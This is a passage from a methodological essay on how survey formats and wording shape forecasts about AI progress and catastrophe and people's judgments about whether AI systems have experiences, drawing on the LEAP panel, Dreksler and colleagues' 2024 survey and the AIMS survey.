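Asking for a single best-guess year is simpler than either format, but it discards each person's uncertainty and makes averages unreliable. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, examined a large set of experts' single-number forecasts with known outcomes. The errors appeared to have very fat tails, meaning that enormous misses were much more common than in a bell curve. With errors like these, the average may not stabilize no matter how many experts a researcher adds. The median is safer because a few extreme years barely affect it.

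### What people mean by 50%

Some people who answer 50% believe an event is as likely as not. Others use it like "fifty-fifty", to mean "I have no idea". The second group can badly distort an average. Suppose 20 out of 100 people answer 50% because they don't know, and the other 80 give answers that average 5%. The mean is then 14%, nearly three times the average among people who had a view. The median would usually move much less.

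In the fixed-years format, a person with no idea when an event will happen may write 50% for every date, which makes no sense as a forecast unless the event can't happen between those dates. The fixed-probabilities format avoids this problem, but the same person may pick a round number of years instead.

The explanation that Dreksler and colleagues gave their respondents defines 50% as a real judgment, which could discourage people from answering 50% when they mean "I don't know". A short follow-up question is more informative. It lets anyone who answers exactly 50% choose between "I think it is equally likely to happen or not" and "I don't know how likely it is". The researcher can then report the results with and without the people who chose the second option.

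### Words instead of numbers

Many people prefer to say "likely" or "unlikely", but others may not understand these words as the speaker intended. Friedman (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, cites a general who worked on the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. Sixteen years later, the general was still troubled that he hadn't insisted on figures, because he thought people had misread the word "fair" in the Joint Chiefs' assessment of the plan.

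Some organisations try to solve this by publishing a table of what each word means. In NATO's table, "likely" means 60% to 90%. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested how well this works on 1,202 people. Participants saw the table and then an intelligence assessment that stated a probability in words, as a numerical range, or as both. They then said what probability they thought the assessment meant.

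Readers' interpretations matched the table better when the assessment included numbers, and adding words to the numbers didn't improve them further. People who saw only words were also more prone to the "fifty-fifty blip", an excess of answers at 50%. The experiment tested readers, not people making their own forecasts, but in a survey with verbal answers, respondents also have to decide what "unlikely" means when they choose it, and readers of the results have to guess what they decided.

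Printing a range beside each probability word reduces the ambiguity but loses detail. Grace and colleagues did this in several questions. When they asked whether users of typical AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for the systems' choices, 26% of respondents picked "very unlikely (<10%)" and 35% picked "unlikely (10-40%)". These ranges are precise enough for that question, but in a question about extinction, the lowest one would group someone who believes the probability is 9% with someone who believes it is 1 in 30 million.

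### Recommended formats

| Kind of question | Format | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| An event that most people will put well above 1%, such as HLMI by 2060 | A percentage, with a follow-up for anyone who answers 50% | An extra question for some people |
| An event that many people may put below 1%, such as extinction | The order of magnitude first and then a figure, with a plain percentage for a random half | A longer question, and half the sample for each version |
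| The date of an event | Fixed years for a random half and fixed probabilities for the other half, after asking whether it will ever happen | Half the sample for each format |
| A quantity, such as a test score next year | Quantiles, with an automatic check that the numbers rise | Some people will need to correct their answers |

The question of whether any present AI system has experiences belongs in the second row. Because the median answer in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues was 1%, many researchers may have wanted to give a smaller number.

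A reader commenting on Morris's article suggested asking for the order of magnitude first. Respondents would say whether the chance is between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and so on, and would then narrow it down. They wouldn't need to know how often lightning kills people. But a long list of tiny ranges could lead respondents to think a tiny answer is normal, so a random half of the sample should still be asked for a plain percentage. Nobody seems to have tested this format on forecasts of extinction.

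The survey could then repeat each answer in another form, such as "You answered 2%, which is 1 in 50", and let people change it. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends combining formats like this when presenting risks to the public. It also advises against comparing "1 in x" figures with different denominators. A fixed denominator makes comparison easier but creates a new lower limit. If people must give a whole number out of 100,000, for example, they can't express 1 in 30 million.

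Anyone who collects answers as 1 in X has to convert them to probabilities before averaging. If one person says 1 in 10 and another says 1 in a million, the average X is about 500,000, but the average probability is 5%, or 1 in 20. Pighin (2023) notes that people find this format hard to calculate with. Journalists who combine such figures could easily average the X values by mistake.

Splitting the sample between two formats widens the margin of error for each by a factor of about 1.4, which is a small drawback when the formats can produce forecasts 17 years apart. If a sample is too small to split, the choice should depend on how people will use the forecast. A government deciding whether to prepare for HLMI by 2035 needs the probability that it arrives by then, so it should use the fixed-years format.

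## Choosing which answers to offer

Many surveys ask respondents to pick from a list of answers instead of writing in a number. A list is quicker to fill in, but respondents may take it as a hint about which answers are normal. Someone without a firm view may assume that the middle options are typical and that those at the ends are extreme.

One survey on existential risk from AI asked people which of 33 listed probabilities was closest to their estimate. Fourteen were below 10%, and only two, 95% and 100%, were above 90%. The middle option was 20%, so people choosing at random would have produced a median of about 20%. A researcher who had asked a similar question with a blank answer box objected that listing so many closely spaced low probabilities made low answers look more natural. The low numbers also came first, though the researcher doubted that this mattered much.

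Small steps at the low end of the list are useful because a 2% risk is twice a 1% risk. But moving from 98% to 99% halves the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and this list offered nothing between 95% and 100%. Anyone who believed the risk was 99% had to choose an answer that implied either a one-in-twenty chance of avoiding catastrophe or none. Without a second version of the list for comparison, we can't tell how far this one shifted people's answers.

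### Splitting an outcome into parts

*Partition dependence* means that the probability people give an outcome depends on how a question divides up the possibilities. Splitting an outcome into several options usually raises the total probability people give it. In an experiment by Tversky and Koehler (1994), people gave a 58% chance that a death in the United States was due to natural causes. Others judged heart disease, cancer and "other natural causes" separately, and their answers added up to 73%.

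A question's wording alone can suggest how many possibilities to consider, which changes how likely people judge each one to be. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) asked some people how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week, which suggests two possibilities. They asked others how likely it was that the hottest day would be Sunday, which suggests seven. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated this with 603 Americans and got a median answer of 24% for the first wording and 15% for the second. The effect also appeared when people had some relevant information. After reading part of a recommendation letter, they gave a job candidate a median 70% chance of an offer when the wording suggested two possibilities and 50% when it suggested ten candidates.

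Most of the effects were smaller than in 2003, and two disappeared, one for a question about share prices and the other for a choice between a safe payment and a riskier one. Partition dependence therefore seems real, but a designer can't assume that it will affect every question.

Explicit lists also produce this effect. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) found that people's probabilities drifted towards equal shares for all the events on a list. People who knew more about the subject drifted less, but the drift appeared even among leading experts in decision analysis, who help others estimate probabilities for a living. The effect also persisted in a 2013 study, summarised by The Journalist's Resource, in which people traded bets on basketball and football results. When the researchers split a range of results into smaller ranges, the probabilities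 people gave the parts added up to more than the probability they gave the whole, by a median of 20 percentage points for basketball and 15 for football.

### Why the total rises

In Tversky and Koehler's explanation, *support theory*, people judge descriptions of events, and each description brings some amount of evidence, or support, to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is the support for A divided by the total support for both. If "an AI catastrophe" brings 1 unit of support to mind and "no AI catastrophe" brings 9, the judged probability of a catastrophe is 1/10, or 10%. If a survey instead lists loss of control, misuse and an AI-triggered war, each may remind the respondent of something the general phrase didn't. If the three bring 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 units, the total is 1.8, and the judged probability rises to 1.8/10.8, or about 17%.

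Fox and Clemen think people start by giving every option an equal share and then don't adjust far enough towards what they believe. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* presents a model of this kind, in which a judged probability is a weighted mixture of the support for an event and a prior belief. Suppose a respondent really thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10%, but gives equal shares a quarter of the weight. With two options, the answer is three-quarters of 10% plus a quarter of 50%, which is 20%. Other lists give different answers:

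| Options offered | Equal share for catastrophe | Answer for catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe; great benefits; modest benefits; little change | 25% | 14% |
| Catastrophe; no catastrophe | 50% | 20% |
| Loss of control; misuse; AI-triggered war; no catastrophe | 75% | 26% |

A detailed list may raise people's estimates by reminding them of real dangers they had overlooked, in which case the higher figure may be the better-considered one. But if people are just spreading their probability over the listed options, the increase is a distortion. Fox and Clemen found that reminders could not fully explain their results, so at least some of the increase is probably distortion.

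A pull towards equal shares may also help explain the surprisingly low mean for "extremely bad" outcomes in the survey by Grace and colleagues. An equal share is 20% in their list of five outcomes but 50% in a single yes-or-no question about extinction, so the list would have pulled high answers down further. The questions also differed in other ways, so this is only a possibility.

### Three scenarios for 2030

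The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's first three waves, which included 339 experts. In the first wave, respondents read about slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and divided 100% among the three.

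Even the slow scenario included substantial progress. In it, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and produce a three-minute song as good as a major label's. Household robots could load a dishwasher in some modern homes, though slowly and with occasional help. In the rapid scenario, AI could outperform every freelance software engineer and write a prize-winning novel.

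In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) objected that the survey's slowest option already assumed a great deal of progress. Respondents who expected AI to stagnate had no option that matched their view, and the label "slow" could make substantial progress seem like the minimum to expect. Bouchard later pointed out that forecasters on the website Metaculus didn't expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032.

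One of the report's authors replied, in a personal capacity, that panelists were choosing the scenario that *best matched* the level of progress, so the slow scenario included anything slower and the rapid scenario anything faster. Other questions covered the extremes. In one, panelists rated AI's impact by 2040 on a six-level scale, from the impact of a leading brand of windshield wipers to that of the rise of humans. The author added that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened.

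The reply answers the complaint that pessimists had no valid option, but not the one about what the options suggested. Someone who understands "best matching" can still take the lowest scenario as a sensible minimum. The impact scale doesn't solve this problem either, because AI could have a large impact by 2040 even if its abilities stopped improving before 2030. Murphy and colleagues also summarised the slow scenario as a plateau "at close-to-current levels", but someone who read the full description might not have understood it that way.

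Part of the disagreement probably arose because each scenario combined several kinds of progress. By May 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the eighth wave, an AI model could complete software tasks of about three hours 80% of the time. The slow scenario required success on only about half of eight-hour jobs, so its software part may already have been nearly or fully met, but its household robots had to be judged separately. Someone who expected fast progress in software and none in robotics had to decide how much weight to give each.

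We can't tell from the results whether the list pulled people towards equal shares. The public gave the rapid scenario 26% on average and the experts 23%, although the public expected less progress than experts on most other questions. Partition dependence would predict this if people who know less stay closer to an equal third. But on the impact scale, where an equal share for the top two levels would also be a third, the experts were closer to it, at 32% against the public's 22%. A second version of the scenarios, with a real standstill at the bottom, would be a much better test.

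### A share of votes is not a chance

Another problem was that the scenario question asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030, but Murphy and colleagues first reported the answers as the probability of each scenario, with a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress.

Suppose Clara thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 85 out of 100 panelists to choose "rapid". If it doesn't, she expects 20 to choose "rapid" anyway, since people disagree about what counts. She should therefore expect a share of about 35% (0.23 × 85 + 0.77 × 20). If she had predicted a share of 23%, that would have implied she gave rapid progress only about a 5% chance, because 0.05 × 85 + 0.95 × 20 is about 23. The share and the chance are sure to be equal only if she expects the panel to be unanimous and right.

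Bouchard compared this to an election forecast. A candidate expected to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.

titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, works through a similar calculation and adds that the best answer also depends on the scoring rule. The panel's rule penalised the square of the error, which rewards a forecaster for giving the average expected share. With a penalty for the plain size of the error, Clara should answer 20%, the share she expects in the more likely case. Few respondents can have worked this out after reading more than three pages of scenarios. One superforecaster said he had answered as if the question asked for the chance of each scenario, and others probably did the same. So nobody can convert the published 23% into a probability, because it may mix answers to different questions.

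The researchers asked about votes because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas the institute can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. titotal accepts this reason but would also ask people how likely they think rapid progress is. titotal would then ask for either the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common answer or the share of the panel that will choose it if progress is rapid.

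The institute corrected the report, as Bouchard noted on 2 December 2025. In the corrected version, the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The researchers maintain that the error did not greatly affect their main findings. That is fair, since it concerned one of 18 questions and each finding had other evidence behind it, but that question was the closest to what many readers wanted to know.

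The author who replied to Bouchard also said that LEAP was testing the effects of framing and would share more results later. The institute's summary of the eighth wave, from April and May 2026, reports no such test. That wave included a clearer question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at almost all non-physical work, at a limited cost. Respondents gave the probability that more than half the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI existed. The institute can still check the result, but respondents don't have to predict a share of votes.

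### Leaving out "never" and "don't know"

The AGI question also let people say that AGI might not happen. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100 and, if that happened, a median year of 2050. If we treat these medians as one person's forecast, the overall chance by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%. It reaches 50% when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5%, which would be around 2057, since experts gave 2065 as the year for 75%. A survey that asked only for a year would have missed the 20% chance that the panel would not agree AGI existed before 2100.

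A list of dates that ends with "after 2100" also groups people who expect an event in 2110 with people who think it impossible. "Never" and "don't know" should each be a separate option, because someone who is confident that the event won't happen is not unsure about when it will.

Making people choose an answer when they don't know can change the result a lot. Suppose 100 respondents must choose one of three scenarios. Sixty have a view, and six of them, or 10%, choose rapid progress. If the other 40 have no idea and spread themselves evenly over the three scenarios, about 13 more will choose rapid progress. The published figure will be 19%, almost double the share among people with a view.

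If a survey offers "don't know", some people with a rough opinion will choose it to save effort. The public may also choose it more often than specialists, which makes the two groups' remaining answers harder to compare. A follow-up asking for a best guess recovers some of those opinions, as long as the researcher reports the guesses separately. But "not sure" may be the most accurate answer a person can give to a yes-or-no question about AI sentience.

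### Building the list

It helps to first ask a small group the question without options. Their answers show how wide a range the options have to cover, and the lowest and highest options should go beyond what nearly everyone says. For a question about progress, the lowest option should be "no progress."

Each option should describe one kind of change. A question about software by the end of 2030 could ask people to divide 100% among these options, using the panel's own milestones:

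- AI can do no more software work than it could in 2025.
- It can do more than in 2025, but less than half of jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- It can do at least half of one-day jobs, but not almost all five-day jobs.
- It can do almost all five-day jobs, but the best human engineers still outperform it.
- No human engineer can outperform it.

"Don't know" would be a separate box, and robots would need their own question. If the list offers probabilities, a low option such as 0.1% needs a matching high option of 99.9%.

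For a catastrophe with several causes, the survey should ask for the total probability before listing the causes, so that the number of answer boxes can't inflate it. If the causes have to come first, a random half of respondents should instead get a list that splits up the good outcomes. In the worked example above, the two four-option lists gave 26% and 14%, a gap of about 12 points, while the equal share for catastrophe differed by 50 points. Dividing 12 by 50 gives roughly the quarter weight that the respondent put on equal shares. With real respondents this would be only an estimate, because some of the gap could come from the lists reminding people of possibilities, but readers would still know how much the risk figure depended on the list.

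## Wording questions about AI minds

In *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, Colombatto and Fleming (2024) found that 67% of roughly 300 people in the United States attributed some consciousness to ChatGPT. In the 2023 AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, described in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, 19% of US adults said that some existing AI was sentient. A year later, Dreksler and colleagues found that the median member of the public gave a 5% chance that any AI system had subjective experience, and the median AI researcher gave 1%.

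The researchers used different words, named different systems, offered different kinds of answer and counted the answers in different ways, so the difference between these headline figures is not good evidence that belief in conscious machines fell sharply within a year or two.

| | Colombatto and Fleming | AIMS survey | Dreksler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | Experience | Sentience | Subjective experience |
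| System | ChatGPT | Any existing robot or AI | Any existing AI system |
| Answer | Rating from 1 to 100 | Yes, no or not sure | Probability from 0% to 100% |
| Figure reported | Share above the lowest rating | Share answering yes | Median |
| Respondents | About 300 people | 1,169 US adults | 368 US adults and 265 AI researchers |
| Result | 67% | 19% | 5% and 1% |

### How a low rating becomes a majority

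Colombatto and Fleming's scale ran from ChatGPT being clearly not capable of experience to it being clearly capable. The 67% includes everyone who chose a rating above the lowest point. Suppose that out of 100 people, 33 choose 1, 45 choose 10 and 22 choose 60. Then 67 people have attributed "some" consciousness to ChatGPT, even though the average rating is 18 and only 22 people are above the middle of the scale.

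A rating of 10 is also ambiguous. One person may mean there is a small chance that ChatGPT has experiences, and another that it certainly has very faint ones. Neither answer is an unqualified yes, but the University of Waterloo's news page about the study is headlined "Is AI conscious? Most people say yes".

The same counting rule gives a similar result in the 2024 survey. At least a quarter of the public sample put the chance that an AI system had subjective experience at exactly 0%, and at least half put it at 5% or more, so the share above zero was between 50% and 75%, a range that includes 67%. The same range applies to the AI researchers, so a journalist could truthfully report that most AI researchers think AI might already have experiences, even though their median estimate was 1%.

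The 2024 survey also produced a figure close to the 19% who said yes in the AIMS survey. Before giving probabilities, respondents picked the earliest year in which an AI system would be more likely than not to have subjective experience, and 18% of the public picked the current year. So one sample of US adults supports three headlines: most people don't rule out experience in AI, about one in five think it probably exists already, and the typical person gives it a 5% chance. In the AIMS survey, another 39% were "not sure", so 58% didn't rule it out there either.

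The counting rule therefore seems to explain most of the disagreement among the three studies. The choice of system can't explain it. Anyone who thinks ChatGPT has experiences must also think that some AI system does, so if only the system mattered, the question about ChatGPT should have produced the lowest figure.

The answer format can also affect whether opinion seems to have changed over time. Between 2021 and 2023, the share of people in the AIMS survey who said that some AI was sentient did not change significantly. But the average rating of how far AI has feelings, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 33.7 to 36.5, which was a statistically significant increase. Many people may have become slightly more willing to attribute feelings to AI without moving from "no" to "yes". The 36.5 is an average rating of degree, not the percentage of people who think AI has feelings or the average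 probability they assign to it.

### The 2024 survey in detail

Dreksler and colleagues recruited their public sample through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and matched it to the US population by sex, age, ethnicity and political affiliation. They emailed AI researchers from the list of conference and journal authors that Grace and colleagues had compiled. About 9,400 people received the invitation, and 6.2% of them entered the final sample. As in Grace and colleagues' survey, the invitation mentioned AI but not the specific topic. Among the researchers who gave their academic position, 42% were PhD students, and only 17% of the sample worked in industry, so the results may not reflect the views of people who build the most advanced systems.

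The definition of subjective experience ended with the explanation that "there is something it is like to be that AI system". This phrase comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who asked in 1974 what it is like to be a bat. A camera registers light, but presumably there is nothing it is like to be a camera. Respondents could reread the definition at any time by moving the cursor over the term.

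The first three rows of the table below come from the half of each sample that answered in the fixed-years format. All respondents also estimated the chance that AI would never have subjective experience.

| AI has subjective experience | Researchers: median | Researchers: mean | Public: median | Public: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In 2024 | 1% | 12% | 5% | 16% |
| By 2034 | 25% | 34% | 30% | 36% |
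| By 2100 | 70% | 61% | 60% | 58% |
| Never | 10% | 29% | 25% | 37% |

The medians make the expected change look larger than the means do. Among researchers, the median rises from 1% for 2024 to 70% for 2100, while the mean rises from 12% to 61%. A few high answers raised the 2024 mean, and a minority of sceptics lowered the 2100 mean.

The two groups' means for 2024 differ by 3.8 percentage points. With samples of this size, chance alone would produce a gap of more than about 3.6 points one time in twenty. The difference over "never" is much clearer, with the public more inclined to think that AI will never have experiences.

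Researchers who used AI more often gave earlier dates for when it would have experiences. Those who used chatbots and image generators more than once a day gave a median date of 2043, compared with 2050 for those who used them about once a month. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* reports that Colombatto and Fleming also found higher attributions of consciousness among people more familiar with AI. Using a chatbot may make it seem more conscious, or people who already find chatbots lifelike may use them more. In the public sample of the 2024 survey, though, use of AI did not significantly predict people's dates, so the relationship may not be general.

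All these answers are from 2024 or earlier. AI systems and the number of people using them have changed greatly since, so the answers are better evidence about how wording affects responses than about what people believe now.

### Which capacity the question names

Before defining subjective experience in detail, Dreksler and colleagues asked about it alongside seven other capacities, each with a one-line definition. For each capacity, respondents chose the earliest year in which an AI system would be more likely than not to have it. They could choose 2024, 2034, "2100 or later", or never.

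| Capacity | Public: already in 2024 | Researchers: already in 2024 | Public: never | Researchers: never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 59% | 40% | 6% | 1% |
| Perception and awareness | 25% | 41% | 18% | 2% |
| Subjective experience | 18% | 17% | 24% | 12% |
| Motivation and action | 14% | 26% | 27% | 6% |
| Self-awareness | 11% | 8% | 31% | 14% |
| Free will | 10% | 10% | 35% | 25% |
| Valenced experience | 6% | 11% | 47% | 21% |
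| Emotions | 5% | 6% | 52% | 26% |

*Valenced experience* means experience that feels good or bad, such as pleasure or pain. The public was about three times as likely to say that AI already had subjective experience as to say that it had valenced experience. These views are consistent, because a being could see colours without enjoying or disliking anything. But pollsters will get very different results if they ask about "suffering" rather than "experience".

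The gap between intelligence and emotions is even larger. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) also distinguishes attributing experience to AI from attributing intelligence to it. Asking whether AI "has a mind" doesn't make this distinction, so someone impressed by its reasoning might say yes without thinking it feels anything.

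Near the end of the survey, about 250 of the AI researchers answered questions about "suffering sentient AI systems", meaning advanced systems that can experience pain and suffering. Their median probability that such a system existed in 2024 was 0%, and the mean was 5%. For 2100 the median was 40%, compared with 70% for subjective experience. Suffering is narrower than experience, so these figures should be lower. The word "suffering" may also have made some researchers more sceptical. But the wording was not randomised, the researchers had already answered many questions about AI minds, and the introduction to these questions was about managing the risks of AI that could suffer. The survey therefore can't show how much of the difference came from the word, the introduction or the narrower meaning.

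The AIMS survey is a reason to be cautious about all these percentages. It defined sentience as the capacity for "positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering", which is almost exactly how Dreksler and colleagues defined valenced experience. Yet 19% of US adults in the 2023 AIMS survey said some AI was sentient, while only 6% in Dreksler and colleagues' 2024 survey said AI probably already had valenced experience. AIMS also let people say they were unsure, which should have reduced the number who said yes.

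The AIMS survey's definition of robots and AIs might explain some of this gap, because it included virtual copies of human brains and entities that "may exist now or in the future". Some people may have pictured a machine from science fiction, even though the question was about AI that existed in 2023. The two samples also came from different panels. The 2024 respondents chose years for a list of eight capacities, which made it easy to credit AI with intelligence while denying that it could feel pain. A researcher could test this last explanation by randomly giving some people the whole list and others only the item about pleasure and pain.

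### What people think the words mean

At the start of the 2024 survey, Dreksler and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent in both groups the word "consciousness", "sentience" or "agency". They then asked which of the eight capacities something needed in order to have that property.

| Capacity required | Public: consciousness | Public: sentience | Public: agency | Researchers: consciousness | Researchers: sentience | Researchers: agency |
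|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | 88% | 83% | 71% | 79% | 69% | 54% |
| Perception and awareness | 87% | 77% | 74% | 65% | 73% | 76% |
| Emotions | 61% | 68% | 43% | 36% | 47% | 23% |
| Valenced experience | 53% | 59% | 43% | 32% | 40% | 25% |
| Subjective experience | 51% | 49% | 45% | 53% | 55% | 27% |

Many philosophers use "consciousness" to mean subjective experience, but only about half of each group thought that consciousness required it. Many more chose self-awareness. A mouse in pain may have experiences without being aware of itself as an individual, so someone who thinks consciousness requires self-awareness could deny that the mouse is conscious while agreeing that it feels pain. The one-line definition may partly explain the result, because some people may not have recognised "experiences that feel like something from a single point of view" as what they call consciousness.

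"Consciousness" and "sentience" differ less than the philosophical literature might suggest. Of the eight capacities compared, only perception showed a difference clearly larger than chance would produce among members of the public, with about 270 people per word. Among researchers, emotions and self-awareness showed such differences. With 16 comparisons across the two groups, one of these differences could easily be a fluke. "Agency" is further from both words, especially among researchers.

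This experiment shows what people associate with each word, but not how changing the word would affect their answers about AI. To find out, a researcher would have to ask one group whether ChatGPT is conscious and another whether it is sentient. Even when a survey defines the word, people might still rely on what they already associate with it. This is unlikely to explain the high figure in the AIMS survey, though. If people had used their own definition of sentience, most would have required self-awareness too, and only 11% of the public thought AI had that.

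### Seeing red and feeling pain

Philosophers tested these words well before anyone could chat with a language model. In *Intuitions about Consciousness*, Knobe and Prinz (2008) asked people how natural sentences about a company sounded. Saying that a company wanted or intended something sounded fine to them, but saying that it was experiencing joy sounded odd. Knobe and Prinz concluded that people attribute thoughts and goals to many kinds of things but attribute experience only to beings with the right kind of body.

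In one of their comparisons, people thought it sounded fine to say that a company was upset about a court ruling, but strange to say that it was "feeling upset". However, only the first sentence included what the company was upset about. Arico (2010), in *Folk Psychology, Consciousness, and Context Effects*, found that sentences about a company's feelings became more acceptable when they included this kind of context. So the word "feeling" may not have caused the whole difference.

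Ratings of how natural a sentence sounds are also an indirect measure of belief. People say the stock market is nervous, or that a car doesn't want to start, without thinking either has a mind. Someone who agrees that a chatbot "wants to help" may be speaking the same way.

Huebner (2010), in *Commonsense Concepts of Phenomenal Consciousness*, asked people about robots and humans, some with a human brain and some with a computer in its place. Participants were more willing to say that a robot with a computer for a brain had beliefs than that it felt pain or happiness. Similarly, in the 2024 survey, the public readily attributed intelligence to AI, but not emotions.

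Sytsma and Machery (2010) argued in *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience* that even the word "experience" is too broad. They described a simple robot that could pick out a red box, and asked people whether it saw red. In another version, the robot got an electric shock, and they asked whether it felt pain. Philosophers tend to treat seeing red and feeling pain as two examples of the same thing. Other people tended to say that the robot saw red but did not feel pain. Sytsma and Machery suggested that most people don't have the philosophers' concept of subjective experience, and that what matters to them is whether a state feels good or bad.

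Their critics have a reasonable alternative explanation. "See" can mean "detect", as when people say that a supermarket door sees them coming, while "feel pain" has no such everyday use. Perhaps people who said that the robot saw red meant only that it could tell red from other colours. If so, they might share the philosophers' concept but not have been using it when they answered.

Whoever is right in this dispute, people may answer a question about detection if the definition of experience uses vision as its example, and one about suffering if it uses pain. The definition in the 2024 survey used both, so some respondents may have been thinking mainly of perceiving and others mainly of feeling.

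Another part of the 2024 survey shows how much mentioning feelings can affect answers. Dreksler and colleagues asked which tasks an AI could do as well as a skilled human only if it had subjective experience. Three kinds of work appeared twice, described once by their popularity and once by their effect on the respondent.

| Work | Public | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| A song that reaches the US Top 40 | 24% | 13% |
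| Music that evokes complex emotions in the respondent | 46% | 27% |
| A novel that reaches the best-seller list | 26% | 16% |
| A book that makes the respondent empathise with its characters | 56% | 34% |
| A blockbuster film | 27% | 19% |
| A film that brings the respondent to tears and laughter | 51% | 30% |

A song that reaches the Top 40 has presumably moved some of its listeners. But a song can be a hit without moving anyone deeply, so the tasks in each pair differ and this is not a strict framing effect. Even so, in most of these pairs, the share of people who thought AI would need experience roughly doubled when the task was described in emotional terms. People may assume that an artist has to feel an emotion to produce it in others, or the emotional descriptions may have made them think of human artists.

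### Which system the question names

In the AIMS survey, people rated AI in general higher than "current large language models" on each of four mental capacities. The average rating for thinking analytically was 67 out of 100 for AI in general and 58 for language models. For having feelings, the averages were 37 and 32.

People may really have thought language models had less of a mind than other AI, but the definitions could also have contributed. The survey described robots and AIs as "intelligent entities built by humans" and language models as "algorithms" trained on massive datasets to recognise, summarise and generate text. An entity sounds more like something with feelings than an algorithm does. The ratings also came from separate surveys a month or two apart, so only a randomised comparison could separate the effect of the system from the effect of its description.

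The AIMS survey also asked how much moral concern people should show for eleven kinds of AI, on a scale from 1 to 5. Exact digital copies of human brains averaged 3.43, human-like companion robots 3.34 and characters in video games 2.46. "AI personal assistants" averaged 3.02 and "complex language algorithms" 2.90. Both phrases could describe ChatGPT, so here a fairly large change in description went with only a small difference in concern. Everyone rated all eleven, which may have encouraged people to think about how the AIs differed.

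Descriptions and appearance affect judgments about robots too. Dreksler and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, report that people attribute more of a mind to a robot that looks human, expresses emotion or interacts socially. In an experiment by Broadbent and colleagues (2013), *Robots with Display Screens*, a robot with a more human-like face on its screen seemed to have more of a mind. People were also more likely to see human qualities in a robot that shared their gender, nationality or personality. If a survey's introduction gives the AI a name, a face or a friendly manner, people may rate its mind higher than if the same software were described neutrally.

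Naming one product creates a different problem, because "ChatGPT" refers to whichever model OpenAI is offering at the time. The same question asked two years apart may be about two very different systems. A question about "any AI system" avoids this, but it includes systems that respondents have never used or heard of. Someone who is certain that ChatGPT feels nothing may still allow a small chance that a laboratory has built a system that does have feelings.

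### When the AI talks about itself

In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine argued that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, based on conversations in which it said it had feelings. But language models learn from enormous amounts of text written by people who have feelings, so they could produce fluent descriptions of feelings whether or not they experience anything.

When Dreksler and colleagues asked whose views matter in deciding whether an AI has subjective experience, 48% of the public and 34% of the researchers rated what the AI itself says as very or extremely important. About three-quarters of each group rated the views of neuroscientists and psychologists that highly.

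However, people don't always know what influences them. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes an earlier survey in which people read a language model's side of a dialogue and judged how conscious it seemed. Signs of self-reflection and emotion affected their judgments more than signs of knowledge did. According to *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, research on such dialogue has found that admitting possible error, using an emotional tone and referring to a personal past all make a model seem more conscious.

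The same feature made a model seem more conscious to some people and less conscious to others. For example, a claim to have feelings may move one reader but strike another as an obvious imitation. If the two reactions are equally common, the average won't change, and a researcher who compares only averages could wrongly conclude that the AI's words made no difference to anyone. Comparing how widely the answers are spread would help show whether this had happened.

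An AI's statements could still be evidence about its mind, but a survey that shows people a conversation with a chatbot partly measures their reaction to that conversation. The simplest test would be to show randomly chosen groups the same exchange with one line changed, so that the AI says it has feelings, says it has none, or doesn't mention the subject.

### Now, later or in principle

In a 2020 survey of philosophers by Bourget and Chalmers, 82% rejected or leaned against the view that current AI systems were conscious, and 3% accepted or leaned towards it. When asked about future systems, 39% were in favour and 27% against. At a conference on consciousness in 2018 and 2019, about two-thirds of the experts surveyed said that machines, current *or future*, could have consciousness. A headline that omits "or future" would make these experts sound far more confident about today's machines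 than they were.

"Could" also gets more agreement than "will". In *Futures with Digital Minds*, the experts' median probability was 90% that minds of this kind were possible in principle, and 65% that somebody would create one by 2100. Similarly, in Dreksler and colleagues' survey, 67% of AI researchers said suffering AI was possible at some point in the future, but the median probability that it would exist by 2100 was 40%. As with the question about whether a catastrophe was plausible, someone who puts the chance of suffering AI at only 1% could still say it is possible.

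### Questions about how to treat such an AI

Wording may matter as much in questions about how people should treat AIs as in questions about whether AIs have minds. In the AIMS survey, 61% of people agreed that torturing robots or AIs is wrong, and 76% agreed when the statement was about *sentient* ones. Agreement that damaging them without their consent is wrong was 46% without the word "sentient" and 65% with it. But support for campaigns against exploiting them hardly differed, at 53% and 56%. The two versions went to different samples in the spring and summer of 2023. The groups were not randomised, but both were nationally representative, and differences of 15 to 19 points are probably too large to be due to the samples alone.

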